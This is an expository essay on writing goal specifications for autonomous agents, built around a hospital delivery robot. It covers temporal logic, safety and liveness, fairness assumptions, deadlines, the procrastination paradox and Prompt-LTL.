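# Specifying an agent's goal: demanding too much, demanding too little, and setting time limits

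## What a goal specification is, and the two ways to get it wrong

A goal specification states precisely which behaviours of an agent count as correct. The agent can be a robot, a piece of software or any other machine that acts for a while without new instructions at each step. Much of the vocabulary for these specifications comes from computer scientists of the 1970s and 1980s, who wanted to prove that programs running side by side would do what their designers intended. The writer of a specification has to decide what counts as success and set a deadline for it. A specification can go wrong by requiring more than any agent could achieve or so little that a useless agent passes.

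Take a hospital robot that must bring a parcel from the pharmacy on the ground floor to a ward on the third. It cannot climb stairs, so it needs a lift. The hospital's manager could word its goal in at least four ways:

- The robot always succeeds: each order leads to one trip, and that trip ends with the parcel at the ward.
- The robot eventually succeeds: the parcel reaches the ward at some point.
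- The robot succeeds within ten minutes of the order.
- The robot does its best to deliver the parcel.

On a quiet morning nobody would notice a difference. But suppose the lift breaks down just after a nurse places an order. The robot drives to the lift, finds the doors shut and takes the parcel back to the pharmacy. Three hours later, after a technician has repaired the lift, the robot sets out again and delivers the parcel. It has succeeded eventually, but not within ten minutes, and not "always", since its first trip ended back at the pharmacy. Whether it did its best depends on what else it could have done. It may have done its best if there was no other way up, but not if a goods lift at the back of the building was running all morning and the robot never tried it.

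### Runs, policies and specifications

Making such verdicts exact requires defining states and runs. A state is a snapshot of where the robot, the parcel and the lift are and what the clock shows. A run is one complete, possibly infinite, sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the robot and the building pass through. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every run as infinite by repeating the last state for ever when a program stops. This lets one set of definitions cover both a single delivery and a service that never closes.

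A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The same policy can produce many different runs because the agent doesn't control everything that happens. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates controllable actions, which the agent chooses, from uncontrollable ones, which the environment performs whatever the agent chooses. The robot decides when to call the lift, but it can't control when the lift breaks down or whether a visitor blocks the corridor.

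The simplest kind of specification is a set of runs, the ones that count as correct. Alpern and Schneider call any such set a property, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. Three of the manager's wordings are properties in this sense, because anyone with a complete record of what happened could check them against it. "Does its best" is not, because judging it depends on runs that never took place. A required probability of success is not a property either, because a single run either succeeds or fails, and the probability belongs to the whole collection of runs. Properties of runs are the best-understood kind of requirement, but Lamport (2025) remarks in a footnote in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that people want programs to satisfy many conditions that are not properties in this sense.

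### "Always" and "eventually"

The usual notation for properties of runs is temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, use two operators: □, which they read as "now and forever", and ◇, "now or sometime in the future". Let P be a fact about a single state, such as "the parcel is at the ward". Then for a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …

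- □P ("always P") is true if P holds in sᵢ for every i ≥ 0;
- ◇P ("eventually P") is true if P holds in sᵢ for at least one i ≥ 0.

Each operator can be defined using the other, since "eventually P" means the same as "not always not-P", or ◇P = ¬□¬P. The operators can also be nested, and the inner formula then applies to the run from sᵢ onwards. For a robot that takes orders all year, the manager would write □(ordered → ◇delivered), which means that at every moment, if there is an order, a delivery comes then or later.

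A requirement of the form ◇P, with no limit on when P must come about, is an eventuality. For example, ◇delivered is true whether the parcel arrives in the fifth state or the five-billionth.

The English word "always" is easy to mistranslate here. The manager who writes "the robot always succeeds" means that it succeeds on every order, whatever happens in the building. That is a claim about all runs, whereas the operator □ ranges over the moments inside one run. The formula □delivered would therefore require the parcel to be at the ward in every state, including the first, before anybody has picked it up.

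A goal specification also needs to be clear about whether a claim must hold on every run or on at least one. Owicki and Lamport count an assertion as true of a program only if it is true on all of the program's runs. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a program that sets x to 1, then either adds one or subtracts one, then sets x to 10. It has two runs, 1 → 0 → 10 and 1 → 2 → 10. "Eventually x is 10" is true on both runs, so it is true of the program. "Eventually x is 0" is true only on the first, so it is not. In ordinary speech, people often use "can" for the weaker claim that something happens on at least one run. "The robot can deliver the parcel" is true in this sense even if the robot rarely succeeds.

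Exactly one of "eventually delivered" and "never delivered" is true of any single run, but both can be false of a policy, because some of its runs may end in delivery while others do not. Showing that a policy fails to guarantee success therefore does not show that it never succeeds.

### Safety and liveness

Requirements on runs come in two basic kinds, which Lamport (1977) introduced in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. He recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that he was generalising two older notions. Robert Floyd's proofs about ordinary programs showed separately that a program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Few of the algorithms that interested Lamport were supposed to stop, so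 he needed a broader notion than termination.

Alpern and Schneider supplied the definition of liveness that is now standard, alongside a formal definition of safety. In words close to theirs:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation whatever can bring the run back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite stretch of behaviour has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in P.

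"The robot never enters an operating theatre" is a safety property. If the robot violates it, there is a first moment when it does so, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The parcel eventually reaches the ward" is a liveness property. However long the robot has delayed, it may still deliver the parcel. According to *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023), a finite observation can always expose a violation of a safety property, but never a violation of a liveness property. The manager can therefore use a monitor that raises an alarm when the robot enters the theatre, but no monitor can determine from the record alone that the parcel will never arrive.

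Even if the parcel falls into an incinerator, "eventually delivered" has not failed by the formal definition, because any sequence of states may follow, including one in which the ashes become a parcel again. Lamport's book deals with the same puzzle. Someone who knows which program is running can often tell that the awaited event will never come, but the definition of liveness does not take knowledge of the program into account.

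Many requirements mix safety and liveness. For a single order, "the robot always succeeds" combines a safety property (no trip ends with the parcel anywhere but at the ward) with a liveness property (the parcel eventually gets there). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea needs very little of it. Given a property P, let S contain every run whose finite openings can all be extended to runs in P. S is a safety property. Let L contain the runs in P together with all runs outside S. Both S and L include P, and any run in both must be in P, so their conjunction is exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite opening can be extended to a run in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

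A less famous theorem in the same paper makes this one somewhat less impressive. As long as there are at least two possible states, every property is also the conjunction of two *liveness* properties. The split into safety and liveness is useful because the two halves call for different arguments. Proving a safety property means showing that no single step leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. Proving a liveness property usually means finding some quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink for ever, such as the distance the robot still has to travel.

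Combining the two halves can also create a trap. Suppose a robot that has carried an infectious sample must never enter the ward again, and the robot must eventually get a parcel to the ward. If it fetches a sample first, it has broken neither rule yet, but it can no longer satisfy both. *Preserving Liveness* (Abadi, Alpern and colleagues, 1991) discusses this anomaly, in which a liveness requirement implicitly rules out finite behaviour that the safety requirement allows, and borrows the image of a scheduler "painting itself into a corner". Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber had argued that specifications should avoid it. Abadi and colleagues agreed that most reasonable ones will, but thought a ban neither desirable nor possible, because some abstract specifications are simplest in this form and proofs that one specification implements another tend to produce more of them. An agent therefore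 has to look ahead as well as check each step against the prohibitions.

### What a deadline changes

A bounded eventuality, which requires something to happen within a stated time, is a safety property, while an unbounded one, which requires it to happen eventually, is a liveness property. This is easy to miss because both sound like demands for progress. If the state includes the clock, "within ten minutes" prohibits any state in which more than ten minutes have passed since the order and the robot has not delivered the parcel. Once a run contains such a state, no continuation can satisfy the requirement.

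However, if the clock in the model stops at nine minutes, neither the prohibited state nor the delivery ever occurs. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that the standard classification does not fit real-time requirements well, because everyone takes for granted that time keeps moving. He therefore defined safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. Clocks in real hospitals do keep moving, so the problem matters mainly to people who build formal models, and they have found the reclassification useful. For example, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, work with a fragment of a timed logic that is limited to safety properties but can still express that a response comes within a given time.

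This also blurs Sifakis's distinction between two types of goal. Invariant goals, such as never colliding with anything, must hold continuously, while transient goals, such as parking the car or answering a message, end once the agent reaches the target. He rightly argues that an agent needs both, since invariant goals do not ensure progress and transient goals do not keep the agent safe. This resembles the argument for pairing safety with liveness, but the two distinctions are different. Delivering a parcel is a transient goal with or without a time limit, but it is a liveness property without one and a safety property with one.

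### Too strong, too weak, and both

A specification is too strong if no available policy can satisfy it in the environment the agent faces. "The robot always succeeds" is too strong for this hospital if every lift can break down for good, because then nothing the robot does will get the parcel upstairs. Many individual runs satisfy the specification, but there is no policy for which *all* runs do. This depends on the building as well as the wording, so the same specification may become achievable if the hospital installs a ramp that the robot can use at any time. "Within ten minutes" is too strong if a breakdown can last longer than that. Even "eventually" is too strong if the lift may stay broken for ever, which is why people who use "eventually" in specifications usually add a fairness assumption, namely that an action or process that keeps being possible is not postponed for ever.

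A specification is too weak if its author would reject some policy that satisfies it. The standard example is a specification made up only of prohibitions. A robot that never leaves its charger obeys rules against entering operating theatres, hitting people and losing parcels. Lamport notes that, in software, a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Owicki and Lamport give a slightly subtler example, which can be adapted to two robots that must never ride in a lift together. Each robot raises a flag, then looks at the other's flag, and rides only if the other's is down. This ensures that they never ride together, but if both raise their flags before either looks, neither rides at all.

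An engineer with a good model of the robot and the building can in principle work out whether a specification is too strong. To check whether it is too weak, the engineer also needs to know what the manager wanted, which the model does not include.

In one fixed environment, a specification as a whole cannot demand both too much and too little, because if no policy satisfies it, then no objectionable policy does. But one clause can easily demand too much while another demands too little. Suppose the manager writes, "Nobody ever touches the robot, and the parcel eventually reaches the ward." The robot has to use the corridors to reach the ward, and any visitor there can put out a hand and touch it, so no policy can guarantee both clauses. The second clause also sets no deadline, but nobody has occasion to notice this while the first clause rules out every policy. The manager then corrects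 the first clause to "the robot never drives into anybody". Some policies now satisfy the specification, including one that leaves the parcel on the pharmacy shelf until next month.

The manager has five main options for what to require. Eventual success requires the parcel to arrive at some point, however long that takes. A prompt eventuality requires it to arrive within some fixed time, which is the same for every delivery but left unspecified. For success by a deadline, the manager specifies the time by which the parcel must arrive. The best attempt requires the robot to do as well as the building allows, without guaranteeing delivery. With a stated probability of success, the manager accepts that some deliveries will fail and sets how likely a failure may be.

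## Asking only that the goal is eventually reached

The manager's first option is to ask only that the parcel reach the ward at some point. An obvious objection is that the robot could then take a century. Many properties that computer scientists prove about programs also set no time limit, and they have met the same objection. In *Liveness*, a chapter of his online tutorial on specifying algorithms, Lamport thinks it is quite useful to know that a program will stop, even if it could run for a billion years first.

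Lamport mainly argues that liveness is a compromise. An engineer could check safety properties alone, but a program that does nothing would pass most of them. The engineer could also work out how long everything takes, for instance by adding a variable for the time and a process that only increases it. Lamport considers this too much effort for most applications. Checking an eventuality takes less work and still reveals a good deal.

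Requiring only that the goal is eventually reached is especially informative when the requirement fails. A program that never reaches its goal misses every deadline, so refuting "eventually" refutes every deadline at once. One of Lamport's examples is 1BitMutex, an algorithm for two processes that must never use a shared resource at the same time. He has his readers run it through a model checker, a tool that searches all the runs of a small model. Process 0 eventually gets the resource whenever it requests it, but the checker finds a run in which process 1 requests the resource and never gets it. Finding this run doesn't require knowing the speed of either process.

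A proof that the goal is eventually reached often helps the engineer estimate how long reaching it will take. Suppose the proof that a robot reaches the lift relies on each move bringing it at least half a metre closer. From 40 metres away, the robot needs at most 80 moves, and the engineer can multiply that by the time per move. Lamport rightly claims only that such understanding can help, because if the proof also relies on the lift coming at some point, it gives no figure for that wait.

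Timeouts look like a harder case for Lamport, because a robot might follow a rule that mentions an exact time, such as "if the lift has not answered within 30 seconds, call again". Lamport answers that engineers can almost always model a timeout as an event that may happen at any moment. The timing generally affects how fast the system works, not whether it works correctly. If a badly timed timeout causes an error, a well-timed one can most likely cause it too. Suppose the lift answers after 29 seconds and its message takes another two to arrive. The robot calls again, and if the second call makes the lift malfunction, the designer should fix how the lift handles calls instead of adjusting the 30 seconds. This argument is convincing for communication between machines, but it does not help with a parcel of blood that spoils after four hours, because late delivery is itself the error.

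### Weak and strong fairness

The part of a specification that lists the permitted steps also permits taking none of them, so a robot that halts in the corridor for no reason still satisfies that part. Lamport therefore adds fairness assumptions, which can be weak or strong.

He explains the difference with a semaphore, a shared variable that is 1 when a resource is free and 0 when a process is using it. Each process waits until the semaphore is 1, sets it to 0, uses the resource and then sets the semaphore back to 1. In the hospital, the resource could be a lift with room for one robot. Two processes never use the resource at the same time, and whenever some process is waiting, some process eventually gets in. But when Lamport ran the model checker, it found a possible execution in which process 0 waits for ever while others keep entering and leaving.

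Call an action *enabled* in a state if it can happen there. Lamport (2000), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, gives these definitions for an action A:

- Weak fairness: ◇□(A is enabled) → □◇(A happens). If A is enabled without interruption from some point on, it happens infinitely often.
- Strong fairness: □◇(A is enabled) → □◇(A happens). If A is enabled infinitely often, it happens infinitely often, even if it is also disabled infinitely often.

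In the stuck run, process 0 could enter each time the semaphore returns to 1, but another process always enters first and sets it to 0. Weak fairness allows this run because process 0's entry step is repeatedly disabled, but strong fairness rules it out because the step is enabled infinitely often. Once Lamport adds strong fairness for the entry step, every waiting process eventually enters.

He advises implementers to find out whether a liveness property depends on strong fairness, because if the property does, they have to provide that fairness. In the hospital, they could do this by making the robots queue for the lift. Neither form of fairness limits how long the wait can be, but a stricter variant called finitary fairness does.

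Fairness assumptions also have to be compatible with the permitted steps. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives an example in which a number x starts at 1, and each step that changes it multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. "x is odd infinitely often" is a liveness property, but it is not a fairness property here, because a single multiplication by 2, 4 or 6 makes x even permanently. The requirement therefore forbids steps that the rules allow. Weak and strong fairness avoid this problem as long as they concern the system's own permitted steps. Lamport proves this by showing that taking a given action whenever it is enabled, and any permitted step otherwise, always satisfies both kinds of fairness for that action. The robot could also follow this rule and deliver whenever delivery is possible, but "eventually" does not require it to.

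### What no observation can settle

In the conclusion of his 2000 paper, Lamport concedes that it is meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, because answering would require watching the system for an infinite time, and real systems do not run for ever. Liveness only approximates what people care about. They want a program to finish within, say, 100 years, but proving this would require timing assumptions that distract from the argument. So they prove that it finishes eventually, which at least shows that it has no infinite loop.

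The same point had come up in an earlier dispute, when the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against requiring fairness. Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that his argument would make termination meaningless too, since watching a program for a finite time cannot show that it will never terminate. They evidently expected readers to find this absurd, but by 2000 Lamport accepted much the same conclusion for real systems. Looking back on the reply, he also remarked that it had left out the real argument for fairness, that the concept is useful in reasoning about concurrent systems.

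For a single delivery, the concession goes slightly too far, because the manager can see the parcel arrive and only a failure ever to deliver it is impossible to observe. But no finite record can confirm or refute the standing order □(ordered → ◇delivered), because the robot might still deliver every outstanding parcel or might ignore the next order for ever.

### Agents that choose when to act

Lamport writes about programs whose steps are already fixed, whereas a robot may decide for itself when to set out. Suppose the robot's only instruction is ◇delivered, and before each action it checks whether the action is compatible with that instruction. Waiting another minute is always compatible, because the robot can still deliver the parcel afterwards. But if it waits every time, the parcel never arrives and the run violates the instruction, even though no single wait did.

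The instruction also sets no deadline. If delivery on day 1,000 satisfies it, so does delivery on day 1,001, and the manager can never complain that the delivery is late. The lack of a deadline makes eventualities hard for an agent to learn by trial and error.

A monitor cannot report a violation from the record alone, but with a good model of the building it could report that delivery has become impossible. Lamport (1998) formalises this idea in *Proving Possibility Properties*, where "always possibly P" holds if every finite behaviour that the specification allows has some allowed continuation that makes P true. But if the specification lets the robot set out at any time and the lift is sure to keep working, "always possibly delivered" holds even if the robot never leaves its charger.

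Adding a fairness assumption does not fix the instruction either. In a computer, fairness is usually an assumption about the scheduler, which decides which process runs next, and the programmer can often rely on that assumption. The robot is its own scheduler, so assuming that it will not postpone an available delivery for ever means assuming the behaviour that the instruction was meant to produce.

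### The procrastination paradox

So far the robot has waited because its instruction permits it. In the procrastination paradox, an agent waits for ever because it can apparently prove that waiting will do no harm. Yudkowsky named the paradox in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a technical note from a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version with a button.

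The agent's goal is that the button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces exactly the same choice at the next step with the same source code. Call the agent at the next step its successor. Pressing has value 1, and doing nothing has the value of whatever the successor then does. The agent presses by default. It departs from the default only if a component called the suggester supplies a formal proof that doing nothing is at least as good. Such a proof seems easy to find:

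1. If the successor presses, the outcome has value 1.
2. If the successor does nothing, it must have a proof that doing nothing is worth at least 1.
3. Whatever the successor can prove is true, so doing nothing really is worth at least 1.
4. Either way, doing nothing now is at least as good as pressing.

The agent accepts the proof and does nothing. Its successor is in the same position and can use the same proof, and so can every later one. No agent ever presses the button, so waiting never had the value that each agent expected.

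The paradox comes from step 3, which assumes that the agent's theory contains, for every statement φ, the principle "if my successor can prove φ, then φ is true". The successor uses the same theory. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, put the idea informally: the successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too. But according to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if a theory with enough arithmetic proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ is true", it already proves φ. A theory that contains this principle for every φ therefore proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

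Withholding such a principle from an agent causes a problem when the agent builds successors more intelligent than itself, which is the case that interests Soares and Fallenstein. If the agent could work out in advance everything its successor would do, the successor would not be more intelligent, so the agent needs some general reason to rely on the successor's reasoning. Without one, Fallenstein and Soares show, an agent that acts only on proofs cannot justify even obviously safe changes to itself. They call this the Löbian obstacle. One advantage of the obstacle is that an agent using ordinary set theory cannot complete step 3, so it falls back on its default and presses the button.

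Giving each successor a different theory does not solve the problem if the chain goes on forever. Yudkowsky's note presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite sequences of theories that contain ordinary arithmetic, each of which proves that the next is sound. All the theories in such a sequence have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" that cannot be reached by counting up from 0. Such a theory can be free of contradictions and still prove that the agent presses the button at some step n, even though the agent does not press it at any ordinary step. A later press is still possible at every finite step, so the false belief is hard to expose, just as the monitor cannot report a violation.

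Probabilities do not remove the paradox by themselves. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a sequence of agents that consult an oracle, an idealised device that gives them probabilities for one another's actions. Each agent must press if the probability that a later agent presses is below 1, and otherwise may press or not. Suppose the probability of a press at step i or later were below 1. Then the probability of a press after step i would also be below 1, so agent i would have to press, a contradiction. The probability of a press at step i or later must therefore be 1 for every i. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent if none does.

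### What a last step changes

A finite horizon removes the paradox. Suppose the agent knows that step 100 is the last. At step 100 it has no successor to rely on, and doing nothing is worth 0, so it presses. At step 99 it can prove from this that its successor will press. The same is true of step 98, and so on back to step 1. A commenter on the reflective-oracles post likewise observes that the original argument is a chain of inductive steps with no base case.

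Fallenstein and Soares discuss a similar fix within logic. They start with ordinary set theory, T₀, and each later theory Tₙ₊₁ adds the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven handovers, the agent uses T₀ and has to press. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because the same limit means the agent can justify only seven rewrites of itself.

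A more promising repair allows endless rewrites but limits which claims the agent takes on trust. Fallenstein had constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can trust the next about claims that some checkable condition holds at every time, such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" for every t. This example is a safety property, but "the agent presses the button at some time" does not have the required form. To use these theories for general goals, Fallenstein and Soares discount later rewards, which lets them restate the comparison between two actions in that form. Discounting also blocks the button argument at step 1, because a press by the successor is then worth less than a press now.

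Others have looked for weaker kinds of self-trust. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that roughly trusts its future beliefs but can expect to do better than its future self on paradoxical sentences. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) chooses axioms for belief and knowledge from which Löb's theorem does not follow. Better logic can prevent an agent from wrongly concluding that a press will happen later, but it cannot make the agent press promptly. In the finite example, an agent with flawless reasoning may still put off pressing until step 100, because the goal gives it no reason to press sooner.

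### Analysing a program and instructing an agent

A defender of liveness can reply that engineers use eventualities to analyse programs they already have, and that nobody gives a program the formula ◇P and leaves it to decide what to do. Lamport's 1998 paper supports this reading, since he stresses that people reason about a mathematical model of a system and not about the system itself. The reply explains why "eventually" does so little harm in ordinary engineering. Somebody who proves that a sorting program terminates has usually also written or chosen the program to be fast, so the proof only has to rule out the possibility that it runs forever. A robot that works out its behaviour from ◇delivered alone has no other requirement that would make it deliver promptly.

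I accept the reply as a defence of Lamport, but it means giving up eventual success as a complete instruction, because ◇delivered is too weak on its own. An analytical test can also turn into an instruction more easily than the reply implies. If an engineer has a computer search thousands of policies and keep the first one that provably delivers eventually, the test has become the instruction, and the chosen policy may well wait until next month to deliver.

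The procrastination paradox is less relevant to this case than its name suggests. It requires an unlimited future, a goal that doesn't penalize delay and an agent that acts on proofs about its own reasoning. One commenter on the reflective-oracles post doubted that an agent could keep putting off a task forever in real life. Fallenstein and Soares themselves call it unrealistic to model an agent's reasoning about its surroundings in formal logic, though they expect related problems in other frameworks. In a real hospital, every hour of waiting also carries some risk that the lift or the robot will break down for good. A robot that tried to make delivery as likely as possible would then have a reason to leave at once, but that is a different goal from ◇delivered. The manager can keep ◇delivered as a test for robots that get stuck, but to get the parcel moving, the instruction has to penalize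 delay or set a time limit.

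## Asking for a time limit without naming it

A robot can obey the standing order □(ordered → ◇delivered) and still take longer and longer to deliver. Suppose it waits one hour before the first delivery, two hours before the second and n hours before the nth. Every parcel arrives, but no fixed time limit holds for all of them. The manager could rule this out by specifying a time limit, but may not know what number to choose, for instance if the hospital hasn't bought the robot yet or nobody has measured how long the lift takes to answer. A prompt eventuality lets the manager require that some fixed limit hold for every delivery without saying what it is.

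An unnamed limit can appear in an assumption about the environment as well as in the goal. The assumption is the simpler case.

### Finitary fairness

*Finitary Fairness* (Alur and Henzinger, 1998) uses an example program with two processes that run forever. One process flips a variable x between true and false (step l), and the other adds 1 to a number y (step r). A schedule is an infinite sequence of l's and r's showing which process moves at each step. Ordinary fairness requires only that both letters occur infinitely often.

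A schedule is k-bounded if neither letter occurs more than k times in a row. Let Fₖ be the set of k-bounded schedules. F₁ contains only l r l r … and r l r l …. No single k makes a good general assumption, because for any k an engineer can easily build a fair scheduler that exceeds it. Alur and Henzinger therefore take the union F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃ ∪ …, which contains every schedule that is k-bounded for some k. The schedule

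l r l l r l l l r l l l l r …

is fair, but it is not in the union, because r has to wait for one l, then two, then three, and so on without limit. Finitary fairness excludes such schedules. For programs in general, the weak version requires that each run has some k such that no enabled step is passed over more than k times in a row.

The assumption is reasonable for schedulers with finite memory, because every fair scheduler with k internal states is k-bounded. If it picked l more than k times in a row, it would be in the same state twice during that stretch. It could then repeat the same loop forever and never pick r, so it wouldn't be fair. The assumption also suits separate processors whose speeds stay within fixed but unknown limits, since the faster one can take only a limited number of steps while the slower one takes one.

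It does not suit a scheduler that tosses a coin at every step. With probability 1, such a scheduler is fair but also produces longer and longer streaks of the same letter, so its schedule is almost never bounded. A hospital lift may be more like this scheduler. If a repair is equally likely on each day to take another day, no fixed limit covers all future repairs.

Leaving the limit open also keeps one drawback of "eventually", because no finite record of the robot's deliveries can show that they have no common limit. Each Fₖ is a safety property, so a monitor given k can raise an alarm at the first streak of k + 1. But the union is a liveness property, because after any finite stretch the schedule can still continue within some larger limit.

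### What the stronger assumption makes possible

Finitary fairness simplifies proofs that a program terminates. In a version of one of Alur and Henzinger's examples, the robot starts in the pharmacy, where at each step it either loads another parcel or leaves. After leaving, it either pauses or hands over a parcel at each step, and it stops when it is empty. Ordinary fairness guarantees that it eventually leaves and hands over every parcel, so it always finishes. But it can load any number of parcels before leaving, so there is no limit on the number of steps. The usual proof method is to find a whole number that shrinks at every step, but here no starting number is large enough, so the standard proof has to start from ω, an infinite number larger than every whole number.

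Under finitary fairness, Alur and Henzinger add a whole number b to the program. Its value never changes, but the proof leaves it open, and the program may not pass over an available step more than b times in a row. The robot can now load at most b parcels and pause at most b times before each handover. If x is the number of parcels on board and c the number of pauses since the last handover, the following quantity shrinks at every step:

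- 2b² + 2b + 1 − x while the robot is loading;
- 2bx + b − c after it has left.

For any b, this quantity is a whole number. Alur and Henzinger prove that the same transformation works for every program that terminates under finitary weak fairness.

The assumption also makes distributed consensus solvable. In this problem, several processes each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one of the starting values, even if some of them stop working. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no algorithm can guarantee this under ordinary fairness if even one process may fail. This is because a silent process may have failed or may just be slow, and ordinary fairness sets no limit on how slow it can be.

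Alur and Henzinger show that an existing algorithm solves the problem under finitary fairness. In each numbered round, a process announces its preferred value and posts it on a shared board if it finds the board empty. If no process has announced the opposite value, it decides on its own value. Otherwise it idles for as many steps as the round number, then adopts whatever value is on the board and starts the next round. This can go wrong if two processes find the board empty and one posts its value only after the other has read the board. But the idling gets longer each round. Once the round number exceeds the unknown k, every other working process takes at least one step during the idling, so the late post arrives in time and the conflict ends.

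The round numbers can grow without limit, so the algorithm needs unlimited memory. Alur and Henzinger prove that this is unavoidable, even for two processes. More generally, a finite-state program satisfies the same temporal-logic formulas under finitary fairness as under ordinary fairness. If some fair run violates a formula, so does a fair run that ends in a repeating loop, and the waits in such a run are bounded.

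### Prompt-LTL

With finitary fairness, the limit can differ from run to run. *From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2009) makes the limit part of the goal and requires the same limit for all runs. Its logic, Prompt-LTL, extends linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of □ and ◇, with a "prompt-eventually" operator, written ◇ₚ here. For a given k, ◇ₚP is true at state sᵢ if P holds in at least one of sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, …, sᵢ₊ₖ. A system satisfies a formula if there is a single k for which the formula is true on every run. The manager's order becomes □(ordered → ◇ₚdelivered), and the robot that keeps getting slower violates it.

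Kupferman and colleagues argue that designers who write "eventually" usually mean "within k steps" for some k that they don't know or that is too large to write out. In plain LTL, a limit of k steps requires k nested clauses ("now, or at the next step, or at the one after that …").

A specification can also use both operators. *Distributed PROMPT-LTL Synthesis* (Jacobs, Tentrup and Zimmermann, 2015) describes a computing system that must finish important tasks within some time limit and all other tasks eventually. In the hospital, the manager could require prompt delivery for blood and eventual delivery for spare linen, and let the designer work out how.

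### Translating the new logic into the old one

Kupferman and colleagues show how tools for LTL can deal with ◇ₚ. Their alternating-colour technique has three steps:

1. Colour every state of the run green or red, regardless of what the robot is doing. Neighbouring states of the same colour form a block.
2. Replace "promptly delivered" with "delivered by the time the colour changes for the second time". From a green state, this means green until (red until delivered), and the reverse from a red state.
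3. Require both colours to occur infinitely often, so that every block ends.

If every delivery comes within k steps, colouring the run in blocks of k states satisfies the translated formula. Conversely, if a run satisfies the translated formula and no block is longer than k, every delivery comes within 2k steps. However, LTL can require every block to end but cannot set a common limit on their lengths, so the blocks could keep growing, like the waits of the slowing robot.

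Finite memory solves this when a computer is designing a controller, which is a policy with a finite number of internal states. The controller chooses the colours along with its actions. If any policy satisfies the translated formula, so does some controller with a finite number n of states. None of its blocks can be longer than n + 1 steps, because a longer block would repeat an internal state, and some run would then repeat that loop forever without changing colour. Every delivery therefore comes within 2n + 2 steps.

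To check an existing system, the computer searches for a run that violates the translated formula and repeats a state in every block. The part of the run between two occurrences of the same state is a loop, and repeating it can make the block arbitrarily long, so one such run is enough to rule out every possible limit k. If there is no such run, some limit holds.

In the worst case, neither task is harder than it is for LTL. Checking a system is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The time needed grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the size of the system. Deciding whether a controller exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

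### When "eventually" already implies a limit

For simple goals in finite systems, the manager gets a limit without asking for one. Suppose a model of the robot and the hospital has n states and is closed, meaning that it includes everything that the robot, the lift and the visitors can do. If every run from the starting state reaches the goal, then every run reaches it within n − 1 steps. The proof is by contradiction:

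1. Suppose some run has not reached the goal after n − 1 steps. Then none of its first n states, s₀ to sₙ₋₁, is a goal state.
2. At least one of the model's n states is a goal state, so s₀ to sₙ₋₁ include at most n − 1 different states. Two of them must be the same, say sᵢ = sⱼ with i < j.
3. Whatever led from sᵢ to sⱼ can happen again. The system therefore also has a run that goes from s₀ to sᵢ and then repeats this loop for ever.
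4. That run never reaches the goal, which contradicts the assumption that every run does.

The limit cannot be lower in general, because a robot at one end of a corridor of n squares needs n − 1 steps to reach the other end. The argument also works from any state in which an order is outstanding, so it covers the standing order too. It does not apply to the slowing robot, but only because that robot needs unlimited memory to count its orders.

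The proof relies on a goal that the system reaches in a single state, such as "the parcel is at the ward". Kupferman and colleagues give a three-state counterexample for goals of the form "eventually P for good". In a hospital version, the old lift works until it breaks down, if it ever does, and engineers then replace it with one that never fails. On every run, the lift eventually works for good. But the old lift can last any number of years before it fails, so no time limit holds for all runs.

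The proof also fails if success depends on a fairness assumption. Suppose the robot waits for a lift that may stay busy or become free at each step, and boards as soon as it is free. This model needs only two states, "waiting" and "on board", so the proof would give a limit of one step. Without a fairness assumption, the robot may wait for ever. Fairness excludes that endless run, which is the one step 3 constructs, but still allows waits of any finite length. Jacobs and colleagues point out that ordinary fairness is insufficient for prompt goals and use bounded fairness instead. Kupferman and colleagues let the assumption and the goal have different limits: if the lift always comes within k₁ steps, the robot delivers within k₂ steps, where k₂ may depend on k₁.

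Ignoring runs that have probability zero does not help either. *Promptness and Fairness in Muller LTL Formulas* (Busatto-Gaston, Oualhadj and colleagues, 2024) studies requirements that something happen again and again. Ignoring such runs makes the ordinary versions of these requirements much easier to check, but it does not change the answer for the prompt versions. A lift that becomes free with probability one half at each step has zero probability of staying busy for ever, but it has a small positive probability of staying busy for a million steps, which breaks any limit below a million. The paper does recover the easier checking for a weaker requirement that ignores an initial phase of the run. A manager could use this to give a new robot time to settle in.

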